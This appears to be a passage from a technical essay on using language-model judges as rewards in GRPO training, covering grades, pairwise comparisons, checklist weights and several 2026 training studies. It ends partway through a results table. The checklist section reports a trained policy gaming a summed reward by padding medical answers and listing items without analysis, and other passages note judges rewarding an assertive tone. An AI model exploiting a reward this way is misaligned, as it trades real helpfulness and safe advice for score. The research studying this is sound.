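Which format looks better therefore depends largely on the choice of test answers. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would get a perfect result on Tripathi and colleagues' equally good answers, and changes of style would never mislead it. The same judge would score 50 per cent on Yu's landings, which differ in quality.

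Judges often give slightly different answers the same grade, but this protects a policy less than the low flip rates suggest. When a group has four equally good answers and one is assertive, all four get the same grade four times out of five, and GRPO makes no update. The fifth time, the assertive answer gets a grade one point higher than the rest and an advantage of 1.73, so its average advantage is 0.35. With rank advantages from error-free comparisons, it would be 1. Over thousands of prompts, the policy would learn to sound assertive with either method, but more slowly with grades. Grades would also slow the learning of real improvements of that size by the same factor.

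### Robustness or low resolution

Grades protect the policy properly only if the judge gives an irrelevant feature less weight, relative to real quality, when it grades than when it compares. Testing this requires setting an irrelevant feature against a real fault. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that broke one, two or all three formatting instructions, made them more assertive, and paired each with an unaltered answer that followed all three. The added assertiveness made the judge pick the correct answer much less often in comparisons, especially when the other answer broke only one or two instructions. It hardly changed the accuracy of the grades.

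The judges apparently paid less attention to tone when they saw one answer at a time, perhaps because there was no second answer to make the tone stand out. Low resolution can't explain the result. If the judges had the same impressions in both formats, then whenever the assertive tone made the worse answer seem better, its grade would have been equal or higher, and this test counts both as errors. This is evidence of robustness, but it comes from two judges, one irrelevant feature, and rules that a program can check. An essay has no such rules, and a judge grading it may well mistake confidence for quality.

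Huo and colleagues found similar evidence when they added a second of silence to both ends of each clip. The judge UniSRM gave 86 per cent of the padded clips the same grade as before, but the padded clip won only 7 per cent of comparisons. If the grades were just too coarse to show this bias against padding, most of those that changed should have fallen. But on average they rose by 0.01. Either the bias was tiny compared with the range of quality that one grade covers, or it arose only when the judge was given both clips.

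A developer can run the same check on any judge by adding an irrelevant feature to several hundred answers, grading them before and after, and measuring the change in the average grade rather than the share of grades that changed. If the average rises, the judge is rewarding the feature, even if most individual grades stay the same.

### Cycles

A judge that compares answers can contradict itself in a way that grades can't, by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count such cycles with a measure that Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced for human judges:

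$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of cycles of three answers, and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible for a group of that size. A value of 1 means the comparisons fit a single ranking.

Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D. Four answers can have at most two cycles, and these have one, so $\zeta$ is 0.5. A, B and C have two wins each, so each gets a rank advantage of 0.33, and D gets −1. Counting wins turns the cycle into a three-way tie, so a developer who looks only at the advantages will not notice the contradiction.

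How often judges contradict themselves depends on what counts as a contradiction. Tripathi and colleagues counted every case where A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C, and found them in 10.8 per cent of samples for a small Llama model and 7.6 per cent for a larger one. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare school texts and student essays in both orders, and treated a pair as tied if the verdict changed with the order. They found almost no strict cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In 4 to 29 per cent of triples, however, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie.

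That pattern need not be an error. If a judge can detect only quality differences of at least 0.3, it will give these verdicts for answers with qualities of 7.2, 7.4 and 7.6. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found contradictions mainly among answers of similar quality.

A judge that contradicts itself less is not always a better judge, either. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that reasoned in writing before comparing were more accurate but also contradicted themselves more often. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge could make up a random ranking and answer every question in line with it, which would give it a $\zeta$ of 1 even though its rankings were worthless. They therefore also measure how much a ranking changes from run to run. In their tests on allocating housing and emergency care, a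 Llama model had the fewest cycles, but a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings.

### The order of presentation

Many judges favour an answer because of its position. In the speech study, when one judge compared fuller and shorter sentences and didn't call a tie, it chose the second clip 91.6 per cent of the time. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and to count a changed verdict as a tie.

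Such changes occur mostly when the two answers are close in quality. GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict on 34 per cent of school-text pairs in the quarter that teachers had rated most alike, and on 4 per cent in the quarter they had rated most different. Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. Their most extreme judge, the small model Gemma 3 4B, kept its verdict on only 22 per cent of the school-text pairs, but its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers'.

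Their texts varied widely in quality, whereas the answers in a GRPO group are often similar, so a larger share of its pairs will be close. Every format in Yu's experiment performed near chance on close pairs. Yu proves that position bias doesn't change the expected update if the order of presentation is independent of the answers, and that errors which are most common between nearly equal answers preserve the update's basic direction. Both add noise. A preference for assertive answers, however, favours the same kind of answer every time. Reversing the order doesn't remove this preference, since Tripathi and colleagues found it in comparisons that combined both orders.

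### The number of calls

Comparing every pair quickly becomes expensive:

| Answers in the group | Gradings | Comparisons of all pairs | The same in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

Each comparison also takes more computation than a grading because the judge has to read two answers. Arabzadeh and Clarke compare only a sample of pairs, with fewer than seven comparisons per document. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons for long lists of search results, but it doesn't help with a group of eight answers, where comparing all pairs takes only three and a half comparisons per answer.

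A fair test would give both formats the same number of judge calls. Instead of making 56 comparisons, the judge could grade each of eight answers seven times, and averaging those grades would leave fewer ties. When Landesberg averaged five gradings per answer on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99 to 29 per cent. The judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent, so most of its errors were not due to random noise.

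Landesberg also tested the formats on choosing the best of four answers, and grading did better. Each method was scored by how much of the possible improvement over a random choice it achieved. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, grading achieved 26.2 per cent, while comparing all six pairs achieved 12.3 per cent and used more than twice as many tokens. With GPT-5, the figures were 79.8 and 68.6 per cent. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's grades had achieved only 21.0 per cent in Landesberg's main experiment, so the small samples may be unusual. Still, a format that is better for choosing between two answers isn't necessarily better for choosing from a larger group.

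### Mixed formats

Ranking a whole group in one call takes less compute than other ways of ordering the answers. In Yu's experiment it was about as accurate as comparing pairs, and it can't produce cycles. But the order of two answers may depend on which others are in the list. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama models rank three answers, then replaced one and checked whether the other two swapped places. They did in 7 to 11 per cent of cases when the replaced answer came last in the list, and in 14 to 17 per cent when it came first.

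The judge can also compare every answer with a fixed anchor answer, which takes one call per answer. Each answer then gets only a win, a tie or a loss, and if all eight beat the anchor, their advantages are all zero. Several anchors of increasing quality would separate the answers better. If the judge also confirmed that the steps between the anchors were equal, the anchors would form the standard series that Suppes and Zinnes recommended. The results would then give rough distances between answers without the statistical model of win rates that ordinary comparisons need.

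Allowing the judge to declare a tie achieves little. Landesberg's prompt offered a tie, as Tripathi and colleagues' did, but GPT-5 rarely chose it. Judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdict changes works better, but it requires a second call.

Landesberg's results also suggest grading first and then comparing only the answers with equal grades. In a group of eight answers, comparing all 28 pairs in both orders takes 56 comparisons. If half of the pairs tie, grading first reduces this to 8 gradings and 28 comparisons. GPT-5 was right about nearly four in five tied pairs. But an assertive tone is most likely to decide the winner in these pairs, so a developer should first check how the judge compares answers that differ only in tone.

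## Rewards that add up yes-or-no criteria

A developer who distrusts a judge's grades can have it compare answers or use a weighted checklist. With a checklist, the judge only answers yes or no for each criterion, so nobody has to guess what separates a 7 from an 8. An answer that meets four criteria meets exactly twice as many as one that meets two, so the number of criteria met is on a ratio scale, which is stronger than an interval scale.

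A reward that adds up yes-or-no criteria counts how many the answer meets. To use that count as a measurement of quality, the developer has to assume that meeting a criterion always adds the same amount of quality, whatever else the answer gets right or wrong. Conjoint measurement provides tests for this kind of additive structure, which writing a checklist doesn't guarantee.

### A diagnosis and two points of style

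Suppose a medical checklist has three criteria: the diagnosis is correct, the answer avoids jargon, and the answer is well organized. Answer A meets only the diagnosis criterion, and answer B meets only the other two. The first two rows of the table use the weights that Gunjal and colleagues chose for essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) criteria.

| Weights for diagnosis, jargon, organization | Reward for A | Reward for B |
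|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 (style is optional) | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 (style is important) | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1 (plain count) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The diagnosis has the largest weight in both of the first two rows, but A wins in one and B in the other. The order of the weights doesn't determine the winner, because the result depends on whether one weight is larger than the sum of two others. If A and B form a GRPO group of two, relabelling style from "optional" to "important" swaps their advantages of 1 and −1, even though the judge's verdicts haven't changed.

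### When criteria don't simply add up

For some answers, no choice of weights gives the right reward. One checklist in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. One of its seven criteria is the safe dose, about 150 units. With the weights above, an answer that recommends 400 units but meets the other six criteria gets 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. A shorter answer that gives the right dose, the formula, the reason for a partial correction and a warning about overcorrection gets only 3.6 / 5.3 = 0.68. According to the instructions for writing these checklists, missing an essential criterion makes an answer invalid, but in the weighted sum it lowers the reward by just under a fifth of the maximum.

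A policy can learn to exploit this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical training runs with Qwen3-4B in which the researchers kept the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. They scored the trained policies on coverage, which uses detailed checklists like those in training, and on appropriateness, which uses criteria that doctors wrote and that played no part in training. These ask, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model judged both, and the figures for trained policies are averages over three runs:

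| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum over criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", one model trained this way wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. The incentive also showed up when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

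Combining the criteria differently recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness, so summing them caused part of the loss but probably not all of it. The effect of the summed reward also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing.

Some criteria matter only if the answer meets another one. For example, explaining the reasons for a diagnosis is worth something when the diagnosis is right and perhaps nothing when it is wrong. The explanation's weight would then have to be positive for right diagnoses and zero for wrong ones, so no single weight gives even the correct order of the four possible answers (right or wrong, with or without an explanation).

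Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model mark such dependencies in advance. The judge gives each criterion a probability, and the formula reduces the credit for a criterion if its prerequisite probably fails:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \left( \hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda \right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's probability for criterion $i$, $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted probability for its prerequisite $j$, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. If the judge is 90 per cent sure that an answer uses evidence well but only 10 per cent sure that its facts are right, making factual accuracy a strong prerequisite cuts the credit for evidence from 0.9 to 0.25.

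Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.6 over three benchmarks when trained with this reward, against 66.4 with the plain sum. Writing the conditions into the criteria themselves and then adding up as usual gave 69.9, so better wording alone produced about half of the gain.

### Overlapping criteria and noisy verdicts

If two criteria check nearly the same thing, the sum counts it twice. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare this to a doctor who treats two blood tests for inflammation as independent evidence. On 350 difficult pairs of answers, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6 per cent of the time without a checklist, but only 42.9 per cent with checklists that a model had written from the prompt alone. Splitting broad criteria into finer ones and removing redundant or misleading ones raised accuracy to 70.0 per cent with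 equal weights. Lowering the weights of criteria whose verdicts tend to agree raised it to 73.3 per cent.

The last step is risky because verdicts on two criteria can correlate even when the criteria test different things, since capable writers tend to get both right. The sum counts something twice only when the criteria test the same thing, and the correlation alone can't show whether they do.

Having several criteria can also make the reward less noisy. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, with variance $\tau^2$, the error in the normalized total has variance

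$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\mathrm{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where $M_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of equally weighted criteria that would average out the noise equally well. For the seven bicarbonate criteria it is 6.4, so the total's error has a standard deviation about 40 per cent as large as that of a single verdict. Bhattarai and colleagues note that errors the criteria share, such as generosity towards a confident tone, don't average out.

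Extra criteria also help only if the answers differ on them. Suppose two answers differ on one of four equally weighted criteria, and the developer adds twelve more on which the answers tie. The difference between their rewards falls to a quarter of its former size, but the noise falls only by half.

### Vetoes, penalties and caps

A veto can stop style from outweighing a diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward for content to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria if a pitfall is confirmed. With a veto on the diagnosis, answer A scores higher than answer B under any positive weights.

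However, vetoes make the judge's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5 per cent of the essential criteria that answers meet, and its errors are independent. If a checklist has three essential criteria, 14 per cent of the answers that meet all three will score zero. Lv and colleagues tested a version of their method in which a failed prerequisite cancels all credit for the criteria that depend on it. It scored 64.0, worse than the plain sum.

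All-or-nothing rewards also produce many ties. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each checklist into a single all-or-nothing requirement, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the groups, so those groups gave GRPO no learning signal.

A gentler approach is to subtract a penalty for mistakes. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with checklists, allows negative weights, divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose dangerous advice has a weight of −1.2 on the checklist that treats style as important. An answer that meets all three criteria but includes dangerous advice gets (2.4 − 1.2) / 2.4 = 0.5, still more than the 0.42 for the safe but clumsy answer A. An answer that meets only one style criterion and includes dangerous advice would get −0.21, which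 clipping raises to 0, so further mistakes would not lower its score.

A cap instead limits how much any one criterion can contribute. This matters when the reward uses the judge's confidence in each criterion rather than a plain yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure confidence as the log odds of "yes" against "no". If the gap in score between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't is typically 30 points for one criterion and 10 for another, the first counts three times as much even with equal weights. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gaps averaged 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9.

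Rescaling every criterion to the same gap made the rankings worse. In Fan and colleagues' test, the share of answer groups that the reward ordered entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, even though the rescaling used the true verdicts. Dividing by a small gap magnifies that criterion's noise. Plain yes-or-no verdicts ordered only 31.4 per cent of groups correctly, mainly because they produce so many ties.

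Their own method limits each criterion's score to the range between a typical low and a typical high value for the group, and it ranked answers better than the alternatives they tried. But they defined the correct ranking by how many criteria each answer truly meets. The experiment therefore shows how to recover that count from a noisy judge, but it doesn't test whether the count measures quality.

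### Letting the judge do the adding

The judge can also read the whole checklist and form the overall grade itself. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with a weighted sum. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, and language models wrote a checklist for each one from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tried five rewards:

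- a direct grade from 1 to 10, for which the judge saw only the prompt and the answer
- a grade from 1 to 10 for which it also saw the reference answer
- an equally weighted sum over four generic criteria, such as being concise, that were the same for every prompt
- a weighted sum over the prompt's own checklist
- a grade from 1 to 10 for which the judge saw the prompt's own checklist

The last method did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over the direct grade of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its advantage over grading with a reference answer was small but consistent. The generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific ones because they missed what mattered for each question. GPT-4o mini also scored the HealthBench answers,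 so some of the gain there may come from learning what that judge scores highly, but this can't explain the gain on the multiple-choice test.

The 31 per cent is easy to misread as a victory of counting over grading. The winning reward was itself a grade from 1 to 10, with all the doubts about spacing that this entails, and it beat the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues call potentially brittle. What distinguished it from the direct grade was the information the judge received. A smaller experiment makes this plain. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, and in every row below the judge's grade during training was a single number from 1 to 10:

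| What the judge saw besides the prompt and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A checklist that people wrote | 34.8% |

The score rose by 12 points while the grading scale stayed the same, and showing the judge a reference answer alone raised it by almost 8. An experiment to isolate the effect of the scale would have to give the judge the same information every time and change only how its verdicts are converted into a reward.

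*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to this, since its summed and overall rewards used identical criteria. The overall grade did better there too, on both measures. But a judge that reads the whole checklist at once, unlike one that checks each criterion separately, can detect that the key advice is buried under trivia. The result therefore favours judging the criteria together, but it doesn't show that the steps between the overall grades are equal.

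The exact weights may also matter less than one would expect. In another test by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the importance labels from the checklists raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, and leaving out the pitfalls didn't change it. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 per cent.

### Criteria that an answer half meets

A judge can also give partial credit for a criterion, which raises the question of spacing again, this time within a single criterion. For its research agent, the company StepFun first used three verdicts, with 1 for "fully satisfied", 0.5 for "partially satisfied" and 0 for "not satisfied". The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) states, without giving figures, that agreement was lower for "partially satisfied" than for the other two verdicts, both among strong models and between models and human experts.

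StepFun therefore reduced the three verdicts to two. For desirable features, partial satisfaction counts as failure, and for faults, a partial fault counts as a full one. This removes the doubtful claim that "partially" lies exactly halfway between the other two verdicts. But the policy no longer gets credit for improving from not meeting a criterion at all to almost meeting it, and the developer has decided where to divide pass from fail.

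Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Their judge matched the reference label 87 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy. On four questions with several ordered levels, it matched the label only 38 to 58 per cent of the time, though it was within one level 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Only one question was yes-or-no, so the judge may have matched the label more often on that question because factual accuracy is easier to judge than, say, naturalness.

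Rao and Callison-Burch also used a checklist score as a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on prompts with complex instructions, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts. Using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge cost only about $12 for 50 steps. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The second score is probably too high, because they picked the best of ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts. With new answers and a different judge, the gain was 0.023 and could have been due to chance.

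The answers became a third shorter, so a summed reward doesn't always lead to padding. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but didn't improve on some criteria about content and facts. A policy that learned to meet the easiest criteria first would produce this pattern, though one run can't establish the cause.

### Where the spacing goes

The checklist replaces a grade that is hard to interpret with verdicts that people can check one at a time, and averaging several verdicts removes some of the noise. How far apart two answers score then depends on the weights given to the criteria. These weights are visible, but the algorithm often uses different ones from those the developer wrote down.

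Dividing by the total weight makes an essential criterion worth less on a longer checklist. It is worth 0.625 on the three-item checklist with optional style but only 0.19 on the longer bicarbonate checklist. Dr. GRPO would keep this difference between prompts, and standard GRPO would remove it.

Weights can also be estimated statistically. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) replace the sum with an estimate of one underlying quality, which a relative of the Rasch model infers from the pattern of verdicts. Their policy scored 1.7 points higher than one they trained with ordinary GRPO, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the harder medical and scientific criteria. A model of this kind gives more weight to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones more sharply. A criterion about a rare but fatal error can matter enormously and still get little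 weight, because it may reveal little about the general quality of most answers.

The training algorithm can also change the weights. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that GRPO discards information when it standardizes a sum of several rewards, since in a group of two only the order of the sums matters. GDPO standardizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, so a response that wins on two rewards gets twice the advantage of a response that wins on one. It then rescales all advantages in the batch together.

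In five training runs on using software tools, a small Qwen model reached an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. It formatted 80.7 per cent of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. Programs rather than judges calculated these rewards, but GDPO works the same way for verdicts on a checklist.

Standardizing separately makes the value of a criterion depend on how many answers in the group meet it. If a share $p$ of them do, meeting it raises the advantage, before the final rescaling, by

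$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $w$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers have the correct diagnosis, with a weight of 1.0, and only one avoids jargon, with a weight of 0.7. The diagnosis is then worth 2.0 and avoiding jargon 2.9. An answer whose only merit is plain language beats one whose only merit is the correct diagnosis, although the weighted sum ranks them the other way round.

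Even without such side effects, weights may not set priorities as intended. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers within a length limit. The limit was much easier to meet, and reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded it. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked better. In training with GDPO, accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

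A developer can at least test the weights against people's judgment, which is easy with a short checklist. Three yes-or-no criteria allow only eight kinds of answer, and a doctor can rank all eight. If the doctor ranks an answer with only the correct diagnosis above one with only the two points of style, weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7 are wrong. If good organization improves an answer with the right diagnosis but makes a wrong one more misleading, no fixed weights can fit the ranking. But a ranking that fits one set of weights will usually fit many others. Weighting each point of style at either 0.3 or 0.4 keeps the diagnosis first, but an answer with only the diagnosis gets 0.625 of the total weight in the first case and 0.56 in the second. To choose between them, the doctor would have to compare the sizes of improvements, just as with grades from 1 to 10.

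## Training runs that change how grades are used

Updates that depend on the spacing of grades don't necessarily produce a worse policy, because the errors they cause in the middle of each group may partly cancel over thousands of updates. To find out, researchers have to train policies with differently constructed rewards and compare the results, as several teams did in 2026. Their new methods mostly beat the old ones, but most of these experiments changed more than one thing at a time.

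### Ranks in place of rewards

*GOPO* tests the simplest change, ignoring the distances between scores and spacing the eight answers in a group evenly between advantages of −2 and 2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarize posts, chat and follow instructions, and compared them with models trained by standard GRPO. The rewards came from trained reward models, not from a judge with a rubric.

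GPT-5 then compared answers from the two policies at the same training step. It judged them on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the answer that was better on most of these criteria won. For the largest model, the policy trained on ranks won about 57 per cent of comparisons on summaries and 53 per cent on chat, averaged over eight checkpoints and three temperatures. The confidence intervals come from generating new answers with the same trained policies, so they don't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

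Ranks also made the updates larger. GRPO's advantages have an average square of exactly 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For ranks between −2 and 2 in a group of $G$ answers, the average square is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 1.71 for eight answers. *GOPO* proves that the expected squared noise in the gradient grows by the same factor. A typical advantage is therefore about 31 per cent larger than under GRPO, while the KL penalty keeps its old strength. An optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient, would cancel most of a constant factor, but it would not restore the balance between the advantages and the penalty. The policies trained on ranks did move away from the reference model faster.

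Part of the gain could therefore come from larger steps rather than from ranks. The policies trained on ranks reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. GPT-5 preferred the policies from that point to the final GRPO policies only 50 to 53 per cent of the time, as one would expect if both methods produced equally good policies at different speeds. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the lead on summaries also shrank, from an average win rate of 55 per cent in the first half of training to 51 per cent in the second.

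But step size probably isn't the whole explanation. In the simplest case, steps 31 per cent larger would save about a quarter of the training rather than half. The largest model's lead on summaries didn't shrink either.

A control run could settle this by multiplying the ranks by 0.76, which would give them the same average square as GRPO's advantages. A run with groups of two would be even more informative. GRPO's advantages would be 1 and −1 and the ranks would be 2 and −2, so any difference in results would have to come from the size of the advantages. *GOPO* reports neither test.

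The method also lacks a rule for ties. Reward models output long decimals that rarely tie, but a judge with ten grades will often give several answers in a group the same grade. If a sorting routine breaks those ties arbitrarily, eight answers that all got a 7 would receive meaningless advantages ranging from −2 to 2, whereas standard GRPO would make no update. Giving tied answers their average rank would solve the problem.

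### Win counts and the claim about margins

Wang and colleagues' method comes close to the first of these controls, although they designed it for another purpose. Their judge is a language model trained on about 40,000 human preferences. It reasons in writing, then names the better of two answers, and it cannot declare a tie. In one version, it compares every pair of the eight answers in a group, and each answer's reward is 0.1 times the number of answers it beats.

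If the comparisons are consistent, the rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7. GRPO standardizes these to evenly spaced advantages from −1.53 to 1.53, which are *GOPO*'s ranks scaled down to the usual size. In the baseline, the same judge compared each sampled answer with a single reference answer from the policy, and the reward was the probability the judge assigned to the sampled answer being better.

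The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the main test was AlpacaEval2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4. The table shows the results with the larger of two judges, for policies that reason before answering:

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|
| Score from a conventional reward model | 33.2% |
| Probability of beating one reference answer | 35.8% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% |
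| Wins against eight fixed anchor answers | 39.4% |
| Wins within the group, eight votes per comparison | 40.0% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3% |

Part of the headline gain from 35.8 to 41.3 per cent thus comes from using eight times as many judge calls per comparison. Without the extra votes, the gain is 3.6 points, and for policies that answer without reasoning first, it is 2.9 points. Wang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs, and with 805 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points.

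Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. In a test with the smaller judge, the baseline made as many calls as the group method, but used them to compare each answer with the same opponent repeatedly. It scored 32.8 per cent with a majority vote and 30.1 per cent with averaged probabilities, against 36.4 per cent for wins against many opponents within the group.

Wang and colleagues argue that win counts succeed partly because they reflect how much better one answer is than another, since a much better answer will beat more competitors than a slightly better one.

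But consistent comparisons only rank the answers, so a dangerously wrong answer ends up just 0.1 below the next worst. Contradictory comparisons could in principle produce uneven win counts, but the published algorithm prevents this by first sorting the answers into a single ranking and then rewarding each one for the number of answers below it. Eight answers therefore always get the same eight rewards, however much they differ in quality.

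With anchors, by contrast, the distance between two answers is the number of anchors that lie between them. Because the anchors come from a fixed reference model, this reward is a rough version of the one in *InfAlign*, which is the share of the reference policy's answers that an answer beats. The scale can be uneven, but it stays stable during training. It measures how common answers of a given quality are rather than how valuable they are, and a policy that already beats all eight anchors can't earn any more reward.

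Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons per prompt, while comparing the eight answers with one another takes 28, although Wang and colleagues present anchors as needing less compute. The small advantage of anchors in the table may come from the extra comparisons.

The gain over the baseline more likely came from win counts ranking answers more finely. In a separate test with a judge that rates one answer at a time, 88 per cent of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Rewards like these divide a group into good and bad answers but barely rank the answers within each set, whereas win counts do rank them. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a finer ranking helps, but not that win counts measure margins.

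### Splitting a grade into yes-or-no questions

Patel and colleagues used actual rubric grades. Their Qwen3 judge checked each answer against five requirements, such as safety and factual accuracy, and five softer criteria, such as clarity and tone. It gave each answer a single grade from 1 to 10, and they instructed it to give a 1 if the answer violated any requirement.

The table applies ODRPO, their method of splitting a grade into yes-or-no questions, to the four answers graded 2, 7, 8 and 9. The first three rows give the standardized replies:

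| Question | Answer graded 2 | Graded 7 | Graded 8 | Graded 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 (five questions, each) | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| At least 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| At least 9 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Sum over all questions | −10.24 | 1.31 | 3.31 | 5.62 |
| Sum, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 | −1.68 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Standard GRPO | −1.67 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

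All four answers reach grade 2 and none reaches 10, so those two questions add nothing. The last two rows are almost the same. If we relabel the grades as 1, 2, 4 and 9, the rescaled sums become −0.96, −0.63, −0.05 and 1.64, again close to GRPO's. The second answer's advantage turns from positive to negative, as it does under GRPO. So the method, though called "ordinal", still depends on how many grades lie between two answers.

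The split alone therefore changes little within a group, but it has a larger effect between groups because Patel and colleagues rescale the sums across the whole batch of prompts instead of within each group. Two answers graded 2 and 9 get sums of −7 and 7, while two graded 8 and 9 get −1 and 1. Standard GRPO would rescale both pairs to the same two values.

They also weight the questions. Questions that split the group evenly count most, and in their preferred version, called Gini-Median, questions about grades far below the group's median count little. The weights are meant to limit the damage when the judge makes a mistake. Suppose a group has four answers graded 7 and four graded 8, and the judge wrongly gives one of the better answers a 1. With every method rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 within the group, the advantages are:

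| Answers | Without the mistake | GRPO | Split, equal weights | Split, Gini-Median weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four graded 7 | −1.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | −0.16 |
| Three graded 8 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| One that should have got an 8 but got a 1 | 1.00 | −2.59 | −2.62 | −2.26 |

Under GRPO, one wrong grade makes the four weaker answers look better than average. The split does no better with equal weights. Gini-Median weights keep the weaker answers slightly below zero and the better ones near 1, but the misgraded answer still gets a large undeserved penalty.

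Patel and colleagues trained two policies on the UltraFeedback prompts, with eight answers per prompt. Their baselines were GRPO and MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. The table compares each baseline with its Gini-Median version. FACTS tests whether answers stick to a given document, AlpacaEval measures the win rate against the untrained policy, and IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions.

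| Policy | Method | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 19.0% | 56.9% | 64.8% |
| | Split, GRPO style | 20.0% | 58.1% | 66.1% |
| | MaxRL | 14.2% | 53.2% | 66.1% |
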